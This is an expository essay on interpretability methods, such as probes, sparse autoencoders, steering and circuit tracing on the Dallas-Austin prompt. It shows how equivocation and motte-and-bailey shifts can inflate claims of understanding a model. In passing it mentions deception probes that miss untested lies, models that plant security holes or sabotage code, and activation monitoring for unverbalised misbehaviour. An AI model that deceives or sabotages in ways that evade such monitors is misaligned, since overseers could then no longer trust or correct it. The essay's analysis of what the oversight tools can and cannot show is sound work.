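# Equivocation and Shifting Claims in Arguments About Interpretability Progress

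## What interpretability researchers do and the range of claims made for it

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained AI models. Engineers design the training process of a large language model, but nobody writes the procedures the model uses to translate a sentence or answer a question. Training produces those procedures as billions of numbers, and researchers try to work out what the numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. This definition covers a wide range of achievements, from predicting a model's behaviour on any input, which would settle many questions about its safety, to making a model talk about a bridge,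 which researchers have already done.

Claims about interpretability range from narrow to ambitious. Some report only that one component of one model is active when the text mentions Texas. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI" and gives his company the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A writer equivocates by using a sentence such as "we can now see how the model thinks" to mean the narrow claim at one step of an argument and the ambitious one at the next. Spotting this takes some knowledge of what the methods produce.

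### The methods, on one example

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them transform the numbers at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. At the end, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

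Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B continues with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5%. A person would probably work this out in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which it does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and the prompt has since become a stock example.

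The simplest tool is a probe. Suppose a researcher runs several hundred sentences about American cities through a language model, stores the activations at one layer, labels each set with the correct state, and trains a simple classifier to predict the state from the activations. If the classifier picks the correct state for sentences outside its training set, information about the state is present at that layer. This result doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probes pick up correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

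A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require them to choose in advance. Single neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Researchers call each pattern a feature, though they also use that word for the concept itself. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

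The entries come without names, so to label them at scale, researchers show another language model the snippets of text on which a feature is most active and have it write a description. One description for the Dallas prompt, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), reads "activates on mentions of Texas and Texas place names". To score a description, another model uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine descriptions for eight groups of neurons involved in the Dallas answer. The human and machine descriptions of what triggers a group scored about the same (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77, taking the best of twenty machine attempts), but the machine descriptions of which next words a group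 promotes scored higher (0.81 against 0.65).

A good score can still mislead about a given prompt. The Dallas features in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* include one described as "capital" in the economic sense, as in loans and raising capital, though the prompt has nothing to do with finance. Birardi and Paulo (2025) describe a subtler case in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. One feature looked like a detector for the word "is" until they ran five more prompts, where it also fired at "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital".

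The methods described so far rely on observation, but researchers also intervene on a component to learn what it does. Ablation removes part of the activations, and patching replaces it, often with activations from another prompt. Researchers then compare the outputs. Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons involved in state-capital prompts into 64 groups and set each group to zero in turn. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing another, labelled "capital city first token", made the model answer "Texas".

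Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction instead of removing something from them. In its best-known demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic turned up a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Lindsey and colleagues combined suppression and steering on the Dallas prompt. They found the California features in a matching prompt about Oakland, and when they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

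Circuit tracing puts these pieces together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features stand in for the model's MLP layers. The result is a replacement model made of more readable parts. It is a rough copy: in a small test model, its top next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. For a single prompt they then freeze the attention patterns and add correction terms, so that the copy reproduces the original's output exactly. With that in place, the contribution of one active feature $s$ to another feature $t$ is a simple product,

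$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection between the two. The full web of contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and costs about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers group what remains by hand, draw a diagram, and test it with interventions on the original model.

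For the Dallas prompt, the diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also found direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method for open models.

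### Six grades of claim

A researcher could make claims of very different strength about the Dallas work. The claim scale below, which is specific to this reference and not a standard in the field, sorts such claims into six grades.

| Grade | What it asserts | Sample sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern | The component is active when X appears in the tested text | "These features are active when the text mentions Texas." |
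| Effect | Changing the component changes the output on tested prompts | "Swapping the Texas features for California ones turns Austin into Sacramento." |
| Mechanism | This is how the model does the task | "The model first works out that Dallas is in Texas, then retrieves the capital of Texas." |
| Coverage | The relevant things of this kind have been found | "We have found every route by which the model answers questions about state capitals." |
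| Reliable detection | The method would reveal a given problem, with known error rates | "When the model answers from a memorised shortcut, our test catches it 95 times in 100 and raises a false alarm twice in 100." |
| Guarantee | A bad behaviour is ruled out or bounded over a stated range of inputs | "For no city on this list, however one words the question, will the model name a capital in the wrong state." |

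The last three sentences, including their figures, are invented. For this example, Lindsey and colleagues claim nothing stronger than a mechanism, and they call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Claims about a pattern or an effect are weak, while claims of reliable detection or a guarantee are strong. A weak claim can still be true, surprising and well tested.

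A claim at one grade does not entail the claim at the next. A component can be active and make hardly any difference. Arora and colleagues found that for most of their 64 groups of neurons, zeroing the group on its own had little effect on the model's top answers, even though tracing had identified the neurons as contributors. Parallel routes may explain this, since Lindsey and colleagues saw several routes at work in almost every prompt they studied. Not every feature is good for steering a model, either. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), use features' downstream connections to predict which ones will steer it.

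An intervention that works on one prompt may also fail on similar prompts. Birardi and Paulo repeated the state swap on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of American states. The swap produced the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, against 0.7% for random sets of features, which is strong evidence that the labels correspond to something real. But it barely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, and the same procedure succeeded for only 18.9% of pairs when the task was to name a painter. The 72.8% figure also counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked, with a search over intervention strengths.

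Those combinations show why demonstrating an effect is not enough to establish a mechanism. One of them changes only the features for the answer, which forces "Sacramento" whether or not the model would normally have identified a state first. The swap by Lindsey and colleagues is better evidence because they changed the middle step and the answer changed accordingly. However, the model also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, so "first Texas, then Austin" describes only part of what happens.

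An interpretability tool can reproduce a model's outputs without reproducing how the model computes them. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built toy network that computes in two steps whether exactly one of inputs *a* and *b* is on and exactly one of *c* and *d* is on. A cross-layer transcoder trained on it reproduced the result for all 16 possible inputs but skipped the second step, going straight from input to answer like a lookup table. Anyone reading the traced circuit would have predicted every output correctly but misunderstood how the network produced it. The toy case proves that this can happen, but it is harder to say how often it happens in large models, because nobody has the true circuit to compare with.

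Even a correct account of a mechanism explains only that one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Claims of coverage also depend heavily on what one counts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two figures can both be true, because a person can name the main job of nearly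 every neuron and still have almost no account of how the neurons together produce an answer.

A complete catalogue of a model's concepts and circuits would not by itself detect faults. Amodei concedes this when he supposes that we knew all of them and asks, "So what?" Somebody would still have to turn the catalogue into a test and try it on models with known faults to learn how often it misses one. Even excellent error rates would apply only to the cases tried. A guarantee would have to cover every input in its stated range, including untested inputs and those an adversary picks.

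The scale orders claims by how much a safety decision can rely on them, but research does not have to reach the levels in that order. A probe with well-measured error rates could detect something reliably even if its makers have no idea of the mechanism. Much current work takes that route. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly useful problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards uses such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

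### What hangs on the grade

Readers make decisions based on how far they think interpretability has progressed. Amodei expects a "brain scan" to become a key part of how companies test and release their most capable models. A clean scan is a reason to release a model only if the scan would probably have shown a problem had there been one. Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should lower suspicion of a model only slightly. A board that took the Dallas diagram as evidence of reliable detection would treat the same clean result as a strong reason to trust the model.

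Amodei advises against requiring interpretability scans by law for now, because it is unclear what such a law should require. He prefers that companies be required to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also mentions mortgage assessments, where the law already requires decisions to be explainable. A label that only describes a pattern in the model would be a poor substitute for the reason an application was rejected.

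OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Explaining a breach requires a claim about mechanism, which is different from the reliable detection needed to catch the next one. Cammarata's 90% is a preliminary estimate of coverage, from an essay he calls a working hypothesis.

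## How a claim can shift in the course of an argument

A safety officer who wants to release a model might argue like this:

1. We understand this model.
2. A model we understand can be certified.
3. So this model can be certified.

The argument is valid if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. But premise 1 is easiest to believe when "understand" means something low on the claim scale, such as having found features that change the model's answers, while premise 2 is easiest to believe when it means something near the top. A listener who accepts each premise in its most plausible sense still has no reason to accept the conclusion. The safety officer has equivocated, that is, used one expression in two senses in an argument that is valid only if the sense stays fixed.

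### Equivocation

Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, explained why people fall for equivocation. We can't bring the things themselves into a discussion, so we use their names instead, much as people doing sums use counters, and we assume that whatever is true of the names is true of the things. But there are more things than names, so one name has to stand for several things. His example is a verb for "learn" that could mean either acquiring knowledge or using knowledge one already has to understand something. Pupils who know their letters "learn" what the teacher dictates in the second sense. A sophist could conclude that the people who learn are the ones who already know.

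Aristotle required both the word and the thing to stay the same throughout a proof. If the premises are about a doublet, nobody may draw a conclusion about a cloak until someone has asked whether the two are the same garment, even if they are. The safety officer has likewise failed to ask whether understanding a model in the weak sense amounts to understanding it in the strong sense.

Logic textbooks have a stock example, which Walton (2000), in *New Dialectical Rules For Ambiguity*, traces to a book of 1904: people should obey every good law, the law of gravitation is a good law, and so people should obey the law of gravitation. Older textbooks call this the fallacy of the ambiguous middle term, the middle term being the one that links the two premises. A proper argument of this form has three terms. The safety officer's has four: this model $m$, models we understand in the weak sense ($U_w$),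 models we understand in the strong sense ($U_s$), and models that can be certified ($C$). The premises are

$$U_w(m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for every } x,\; U_s(x) \rightarrow C(x),$$

and $C(m)$ doesn't follow from them. It would follow with a further premise, $U_w(m) \rightarrow U_s(m)$, which is Aristotle's further question in symbols.

Walton advises critics who find an ambiguity to evaluate the argument separately on each reading. On the weak reading, "We understand this model" means that researchers have found features in it, and that changing those features changes its answers on the prompts they tried. This is true of several models, including Claude in the Dallas example. But Premise 2 then means that any model in which researchers have found such features can be certified, and there is no reason to believe that. A model could have a clear Texas feature and also a habit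 of putting security holes in the code it writes, and the Texas experiment would give the same result with or without that habit.

On the strong reading, to "understand" a model means to reliably detect its dangerous behaviours, or to guarantee against them over a stated range of inputs. Premise 2 is then nearly true by definition, provided the range covers the way people will use the model, because a certifier would ask for little more. But premise 1 is now a very strong claim, and finding a few features is very little evidence for it.

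If the word keeps the same sense throughout, the argument is valid, but one premise lacks support whichever sense is chosen. Reading the argument charitably doesn't solve this problem. Walton's ten rules for ambiguous terms include presuming that a word has the same meaning both times it occurs in a text and preferring the interpretation that makes sense of the text. A critic who instead lets the meaning vary, so that each premise is believable, makes the inference invalid.

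In *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective*, Van Laar defines equivocation against an opponent by three conditions. First, the opponent can see several readings of the speaker's argument. Second, she accepts all the reasons on one reading, and the step from reasons to conclusion on another. Third, the argument fails whichever reading the speaker chooses. Quoting Walton, Van Laar says such an argument has "either bite or bearing, but not both".

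The last condition is important for fairness because it gives the accused a defence, which the philosopher Tom Stoneham describes in *On Equivocation* (2003). A biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly, has used an ambiguous word twice but done nothing wrong, since she has good reasons for both premises about the animal. If her second premise is instead that bats have handles, she doesn't have reasons for both premises under any single reading of "bats". Stoneham concludes that equivocation is a failure to have the right reasons, and that the proper defence is to pick one reading and give reasons for each premise under it. A safety officer could therefore answer the charge by producing measured error rates for the dangers in question, even if he had talked loosely about understanding.

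It also follows, as Stoneham points out, that someone can equivocate in a single sentence. A writer who says "we understand this model" in the strong sense but has evidence only for the weak sense is in the same position as the safety officer, even without stating a second premise. To find the fault, a reader has to compare the sentence with the reasons behind it. The writer may not have noticed the fault. Stoneham thinks people can equivocate in their own thinking, when the evidence for one of their beliefs supports a slightly different one.

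Aristotle distinguished equivocation from the related error of treating something true in a certain respect as true without qualification, which he listed among the errors that don't depend on language. For example, someone might argue that because researchers understand how a model names state capitals, they understand the model. "Understand" may have the same sense in both claims, but what is supposedly understood has grown from one behaviour to all of them. Aristotle remarked that this error often goes unnoticed where people generally assume that the unqualified statement follows from the qualified one. The error is easy to make in interpretability because so many results concern one behaviour on one set of prompts, and writers can easily drop that qualifier when they summarise the results in a headline.

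Moving from a weak claim to a strong one isn't always a mistake. A researcher might argue that her method explained all forty behaviours in a random sample, and will therefore probably explain the next one. Whether or not the argument is good, she makes the step openly, so a critic can challenge it. Someone who equivocates makes the same step by changing what a word means partway through the argument, which makes the step harder to notice.

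### Motte-and-bailey doctrines

A claim can also shift over months, across papers, interviews and replies to critics, so that no single argument contains the whole shift. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) named this pattern the motte-and-bailey doctrine in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, an attack on postmodernist writers. A motte-and-bailey castle has a stone tower on a mound, the motte, which is dark and damp but easy to defend. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. The occupants live in the bailey, withdraw to the motte when attackers press them hard, and return once the attackers give up. In the doctrine, the bailey stands for claims that adherents want to hold but can defend only lightly, and the motte stands for claims they can defend but don't much care for. Shackel identifies such a doctrine by its adherents' "systematic vacillation"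 between the two.

The simplest way a claim can shift is through what Nicholas Shackel calls a Troll's truism, an ambiguous statement with a trivially true reading and an exciting false one. His later example, "morality is socially constructed", sounds like radical relativism until the speaker explains that "morality" meant people's beliefs about right and wrong, which society of course helps to form. "We can read the model's mind" could work the same way if the speaker, when questioned, explains that it meant only that some activations correlate with some topics.

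Shackel's account doesn't fit interpretability exactly. He writes as if the motte were always dull and the bailey always false, but in interpretability the motte may be a hard-won discovery, and the bailey may turn out to be true in five years. Most research programmes have a well-supported core surrounded by conjecture, and there is nothing wrong with that. The diagnosis applies when adherents can defend one set of claims much better than the other at the time of speaking, and they exploit that difference.

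Shackel also offers a useful exercise, which is to replace a word with its stated definition. The French philosopher Michel Foucault made dramatic statements about truth and power, and in the same text wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition throughout a passage and was left with ordinary remarks about institutions. Whether or not this is fair to Foucault, anyone can do the same with "understand". "We understand this model, so hospitals can rely on it" becomes "we have found features that change its answers on the prompts we tried, so hospitals can rely on it", which is an argument few hospitals would accept.

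The exercise helps with a problem that Walton's rules don't solve. He tells readers to follow an author's explicit definition where there is one, and to presume the technical meaning in a technical field. This advice is right but incomplete, because it would let a writer define "understanding" narrowly on page two and rely on the ordinary meaning on page twenty. A reader can accept the definition and then check whether the conclusion still follows under it.

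After the term "motte-and-bailey doctrine" had spread, Shackel returned to it on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, to explain that such a doctrine is strictly neither a fallacy nor strategic equivocation, though people commonly called it both. A fallacy is a kind of argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions. People can use the doctrine to commit many fallacies, the crudest of which has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey", but these uses are distinct from the doctrine itself.

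An arguer can usually move from bailey to motte without equivocating, because no word has to change its meaning. Suppose a company announces that its audit shows a model has no hidden goals, then responds to criticism by saying that its audit found no hidden goals in the forty scenarios it tried. "Audit", "hidden" and "goals" mean the same thing in both statements. The company has replaced one claim with another, and a critic who looks only for ambiguous words will miss the change.

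Many people know the idea of a shifting claim from the blogger Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. He describes someone who makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, claims to have meant that all along, and returns to the bold statement once the argument is over. One of his examples is the technological "singularity". Some people predict it with certainty on the grounds that the word only means a time when technology is too different for us to imagine. The rest of the time, they use the word for a specific and much less certain scenario, an explosion of machine intelligence.

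Alexander calls it a fallacy, a usage Shackel objects to. But Alexander's version is more practical, because a critic can check a sequence of moves against a dated record much more easily than they can establish what a doctrine contains and which parts its adherents secretly prefer. The detail about having meant it "all along" is also worth keeping, because it excludes people who admit that their earlier statement went too far.

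### Answering for an ally's words

Often one person asserts the motte and another the bailey. Their defenders then complain that it's unfair to accuse anybody of a fallacy, since nobody said both things. Shackel, on Practical Ethics, grants that this answers the charge of a fallacy, which requires a single argument, but he thinks it doesn't answer the charge of holding a motte-and-bailey doctrine. People who declare that they adhere to a doctrine are open to criticism for how its adherents as a group defend it. Otherwise some of them could keep asserting the bailey indefinitely while their colleagues defended only the motte.

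One objection is that people aren't responsible for what their allies say. A researcher who reports that a feature responds to mentions of Texas has promised nothing about certification, even if an executive she has never met made such a promise in an interview. Critics who forget this make the opposite mistake, which Alexander calls weak-manning. They attack a real but unrepresentative member of the other side and treat the whole side as beaten. He describes this as the reverse of motte-and-bailey, in which someone replaces a weak position with a stronger one that is easier to defend. A dispute can therefore get stuck with each side accusing the other.

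If the critic attributes to the researcher a claim that she doesn't hold at all, the critic commits the straw man fallacy, a kind of irrelevant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates irrelevant conclusion with someone who answers the claim that Calgary is Canada's fastest-growing city by proving that it isn't the biggest. Similarly, proving that nobody can certify a language model doesn't answer a paper about Texas features.

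The objection holds for most of interpretability, because it is a field of research and nobody has to sign a list of propositions to enter it. Shackel's condition is *declared* adherence, which is demanding if taken literally. A company satisfies it when two people speak for the company in their official roles, so a firm that publishes a cautious paper and a confident sales page has asserted both claims. An individual satisfies it by signing a joint statement, or by using an ally's claim to get something. A researcher who tells a funder "as our chief executive has explained, we will soon be able to certify these models" has made that prediction herself. Working on the same topic as someone isn't enough, and neither is failing to correct them in public. Researchers may well have a duty to correct a colleague who overstates their results, but someone who neglects that duty hasn't shifted between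 two claims.

Even when people clearly share a doctrine, the blame falls on the organisation and on those who assert the bold claim (the bailey) while relying on others to defend the modest one (the motte). Someone who has only defended the motte isn't to blame, because she can support everything she has said.

### Cases that only look like shifts

A person who gives up a strong claim under criticism and keeps to the weaker one is arguing as they should. Van Laar shows that the strong claim can also arise innocently. He discusses a Dutch court case about a man with a suspended licence who, after drinking some beer, pushed his car towards a parking lot with its engine running. Van Laar imagines the man telling the police officer that he isn't driving. He is right in the everyday sense of the word, and he doesn't know that the law uses a wider one. Speakers can't always know how others will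 read their words, so van Laar doesn't want to ban ambiguity from discussion. He asks speakers to reword a claim once somebody has pointed out that it is ambiguous. If a speaker then repeats the same sentence without clarifying it, van Laar no longer counts this as part of a critical discussion, because everyone involved now knows about the ambiguity.

A speaker's response to criticism is therefore much better evidence than the original wording. Walton adds that critics should give some weight to an author's own account of what an ambiguous term meant, but should be skeptical if the author offers it only after the earlier meaning has caused trouble. Someone who admits to having claimed too much is easier to believe than someone who says they only ever meant something else. Returning to the strong claim can also be legitimate if the speaker has since found new evidence for it.

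A writer can also state an aim beside a result without shifting the claim. "We have found features linked to deception in one model, and by 2030 we want to detect deception reliably in any model" contains a weak claim and a strong ambition, and a reader can tell them apart by the verbs. A forecast that the company will succeed by 2030 needs its own reasons, but it is still a claim about 2030. The claim shifts when somebody treats the ambition as a result, for example by approving a release this year because "interpretability covers deception".

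Loose wording is often harmless. Researchers say that a model "thinks of Texas" before it answers "Austin", and usually no conclusion depends on the verb. Walton (2020), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Amphiboly*, makes this point about amphiboly, or grammatical ambiguity. Many of the textbook examples are only funny sentences, and he insists that an ambiguous sentence isn't a fallacy until someone uses it in an argument. Even then, it may be an error of reasoning, in which someone jumps to a conclusion too quickly, or a tactic for getting the better of another person. A critic who has shown that the reasoning is wrong still has to show that it was a tactic. Walton's example of a tactic is a roulette attendant at an amusement park who offers "ten bets for a dollar", takes a dollar for the first bet, and then explains that he meant a dollar each.

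A merely verbal dispute can also be mistaken for a shift, because two people seem to be making incompatible claims with the same word. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, begins with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means. Each party may be using the word consistently, so neither need be equivocating.

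Chalmers offers a test for whether a dispute is verbal that doesn't require anyone to define the disputed word. The parties stop using the word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was normally verbal.

Suppose two researchers disagree about whether anybody understands a certain model, and a colleague forbids them to say "understand" or "comprehend". They can still ask what share of its neurons have a description that predicts their activity, whether anyone could predict its response to a new kind of prompt, and whether the available tests would catch it if somebody had trained it to sabotage code. If they agree on these questions and any others they can think of, they were arguing about a word, but if they disagree about the sabotage, they have a real dispute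 and can now state it more precisely. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are worth examining in this way.

When researchers disagree about what understanding is, Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition a subscript. For example, understanding₁ could mean the ability to label a model's parts, and understanding₂ the ability to predict its failures. The researchers can then discuss which one a hospital needs, and may find that they never disagreed about that. Many disputes turn out to be partly verbal and partly real, and this method separates the two parts.

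The test of barring a disputed word has limits. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people barred from using it couldn't state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare, and "understand" has plenty of substitutes. He also notes that verbal questions sometimes matter a great deal, as when a court has to decide what counts as murder. If a law required developers to "understand" a model before releasing it, the meaning of the word would determine which models reached the public.

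The reverse case, in which people seem to agree only because they mean different things, may be more dangerous. A developer and a regulator could both accept that nobody should release a model without understanding it, while the developer takes "understanding" to mean having labelled features and the regulator takes it to mean knowing error rates. Walton recalls the 1977 collision of two passenger jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A pilot radioed "We are now at takeoff", meaning that the plane was taking off, but the controller thought it was waiting on the runway.

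### A test for a fair charge

A critic who accuses someone of shifting between claims bears the burden of proof. For amphiboly, Walton lists checks that a critic must complete before making the charge, starting with whether the suspect sentence is part of an argument at all. The following five conditions serve a similar purpose for shifts between weak and strong claims. They restate Shackel's doctrine and Alexander's sequence of moves in a form that a critic can check against a public record.

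1. The same speaker made both claims, or the speakers have declared that they share a doctrine. Two officials speaking for one company count as one speaker.
2. The critic can quote both claims, with dates and enough context to show how each speaker meant the words. A paraphrase won't do, because the difference between "found no hidden goals" and "has no hidden goals" is exactly what a paraphrase loses.
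3. The speaker used the strong claim to gain something, such as a sale, a grant, permission to release a model, or agreement to a further conclusion. This excludes loose talk on which nothing depends.
4. When critics attacked the strong claim, the speaker retreated to the weak one in place of defending it.
5. Afterwards the speaker returned to the strong claim without new evidence for it.

A charge of shifting requires all five conditions. Someone who meets the first three and then keeps defending the strong claim has overclaimed but hasn't changed position. Someone who meets only the first four has retreated. None of the conditions concerns motive, because a person can go back and forth out of confusion or habit, so a critic who wants to allege deceit needs further evidence. The test is strict enough to miss some real offenders, including anyone whose critics never forced a public retreat,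 but a critic can still show that their claims went beyond the evidence. If all the equivocation takes place inside one argument, the critic needs only the text of that argument to show that it fails on every reading.

An invented company, Northlight, sells a chatbot to hospitals. In March the company states on its website: "We can see what our model is thinking, so we know it will never deceive a patient." A hospital group cites the sentence when it signs a contract. In April an outside researcher shows that Northlight's deception probe misses most lies of a kind its developers hadn't tested it on. Northlight's head of research replies on the company's blog that the firm has "only ever said that certain internal signals correlate with deceptive text". In June, although Northlight has run no new experiments, its sales director tells a second hospital group in a recorded presentation that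 deception is "ruled out, because we can see what the model is thinking".

The charge succeeds because both officials speak for Northlight and the critic has all three statements with their dates. The strong claim helped Northlight win a contract. In its April reply, Northlight replaced that claim with one about correlation and denied ever having made the strong claim, but the March page shows that it had. In June it made the strong claim again without new evidence. The head of research may believe every word of the April reply, so the charge is against the company. The charge would hold even if no word had changed its meaning between March and June.

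In an invented example, an academic named Dr Osei publishes a paper in January called "Understanding Addition in a Small Language Model". It describes a mechanism for adding two-digit numbers. In February she tells a journalist that she hopes work like hers will one day help regulators certify models. In April a critic finds that the mechanism fails whenever a sum involves carrying a digit, and Osei publishes a correction that limits her claim to sums without carrying. In September the founder of a start-up, whom she has never met, cites her paper and tells investors, "Scientists now understand these models, so ours is safe." In November Osei publishes new experiments that identify the missing part of the mechanism, and she again claims to have explained two-digit addition. The critic then accuses her of a motte-and-bailey, with addition as the motte and safe models as the bailey.

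This charge fails at the first condition, because only the founder said that any model was safe, and Dr Osei has neither endorsed nor used his statement. Her own remark about certification was a hope, and she gained nothing by presenting it as a result. She did drop her claim about addition under criticism in April and return to it in November, and the critic might make that narrower complaint, but she returned with the experiments that the critic had shown to be missing. The founder, however, has made the safety officer's argument with one premise left out, and a critic needs only his one sentence to show what is wrong with it.

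## Terms with a weak and a strong meaning, and how often papers mix them

Interpretability researchers use at least seven terms that have both a weak and a strong meaning. A routine experiment can support the weak meaning, but the strong meaning requires much more evidence.

| Word | Weak reading | Evidence it needs | Strong reading | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | People find the explanation clear | Readers' ratings | The explanation lets people foresee what the model will do | Better predictions on new inputs than people make without it |
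| Understand | Researchers can label some parts and change some outputs | Labels and interventions that work on tested prompts | Researchers can predict the model's behaviour, including its failures | Correct predictions on prompts that somebody else picked |
| Mechanistic | The research looks inside the model | Any measurement of activations or weights | The research finds the causes that turn inputs into outputs | Interventions on the intermediate steps that rule out rival explanations |
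| Feature | A direction in the activations goes with a concept | Text that activates it and text that doesn't | The model uses that direction to represent the concept | Interventions, and reasons to prefer this way of dividing up the activations |
| Circuit | A set of components affects a behaviour | Ablation or patching on tested prompts | These components, and no others, carry out the behaviour | Tests with everything else switched off, and a search for other routes |
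| Encodes | A classifier can read a property off the activations | Accuracy on new examples, against a baseline | The model keeps the property there and uses it | Changing the property there changes later steps in the expected way |
| Faithful | The explanation gives the same outputs as the model | Matching outputs | The explanation describes how the model reached its outputs | Matching intermediate steps, including under intervention |

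### The words in use

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which a model has if a person can follow how it works, from after-the-fact explanations, such as a picture highlighting the part of an X-ray that affected a diagnosis. Such an explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe the model.

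The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a test that suits the strong readings of both "interpretable" and "understand". Researchers show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen. The score is their accuracy minus that of people who had no explanation, so an explanation that everyone finds clear could still score zero.

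*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two technical and two cultural meanings of "mechanistic." In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal steps inside a model that turn an input into an output. In the broad technical sense, any research that examines a model's activations or weights is mechanistic. In the cultural senses, "mechanistic interpretability" means either the work of one community, which grew out of AI safety, or all research on interpreting AI models.

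Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was studying circuits in image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and which other researchers had begun to distrust. Later definitions compared the field to reverse-engineering a computer program. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the shift from the narrow technical sense to the broad one may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse-engineer a network without looking inside it. The cultural sense is odder because it classifies a paper by who wrote it, so two groups could run the same experiment and only one of them would call it mechanistic.

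Some researchers would restrict the narrow sense of "mechanistic" further, to explanations that give a complete causal path from input to output. The well-known finding about induction heads would then not qualify. Given the text "ABABA", these attention heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model predict "B". As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, this doesn't explain how the model recognises that the text repeats, or how attending to "B" leads it to predict "B". A reader who sees "a mechanistic study of deception" in a title can't tell whether the study explains deception or only measured some activations while a model produced deceptive text.

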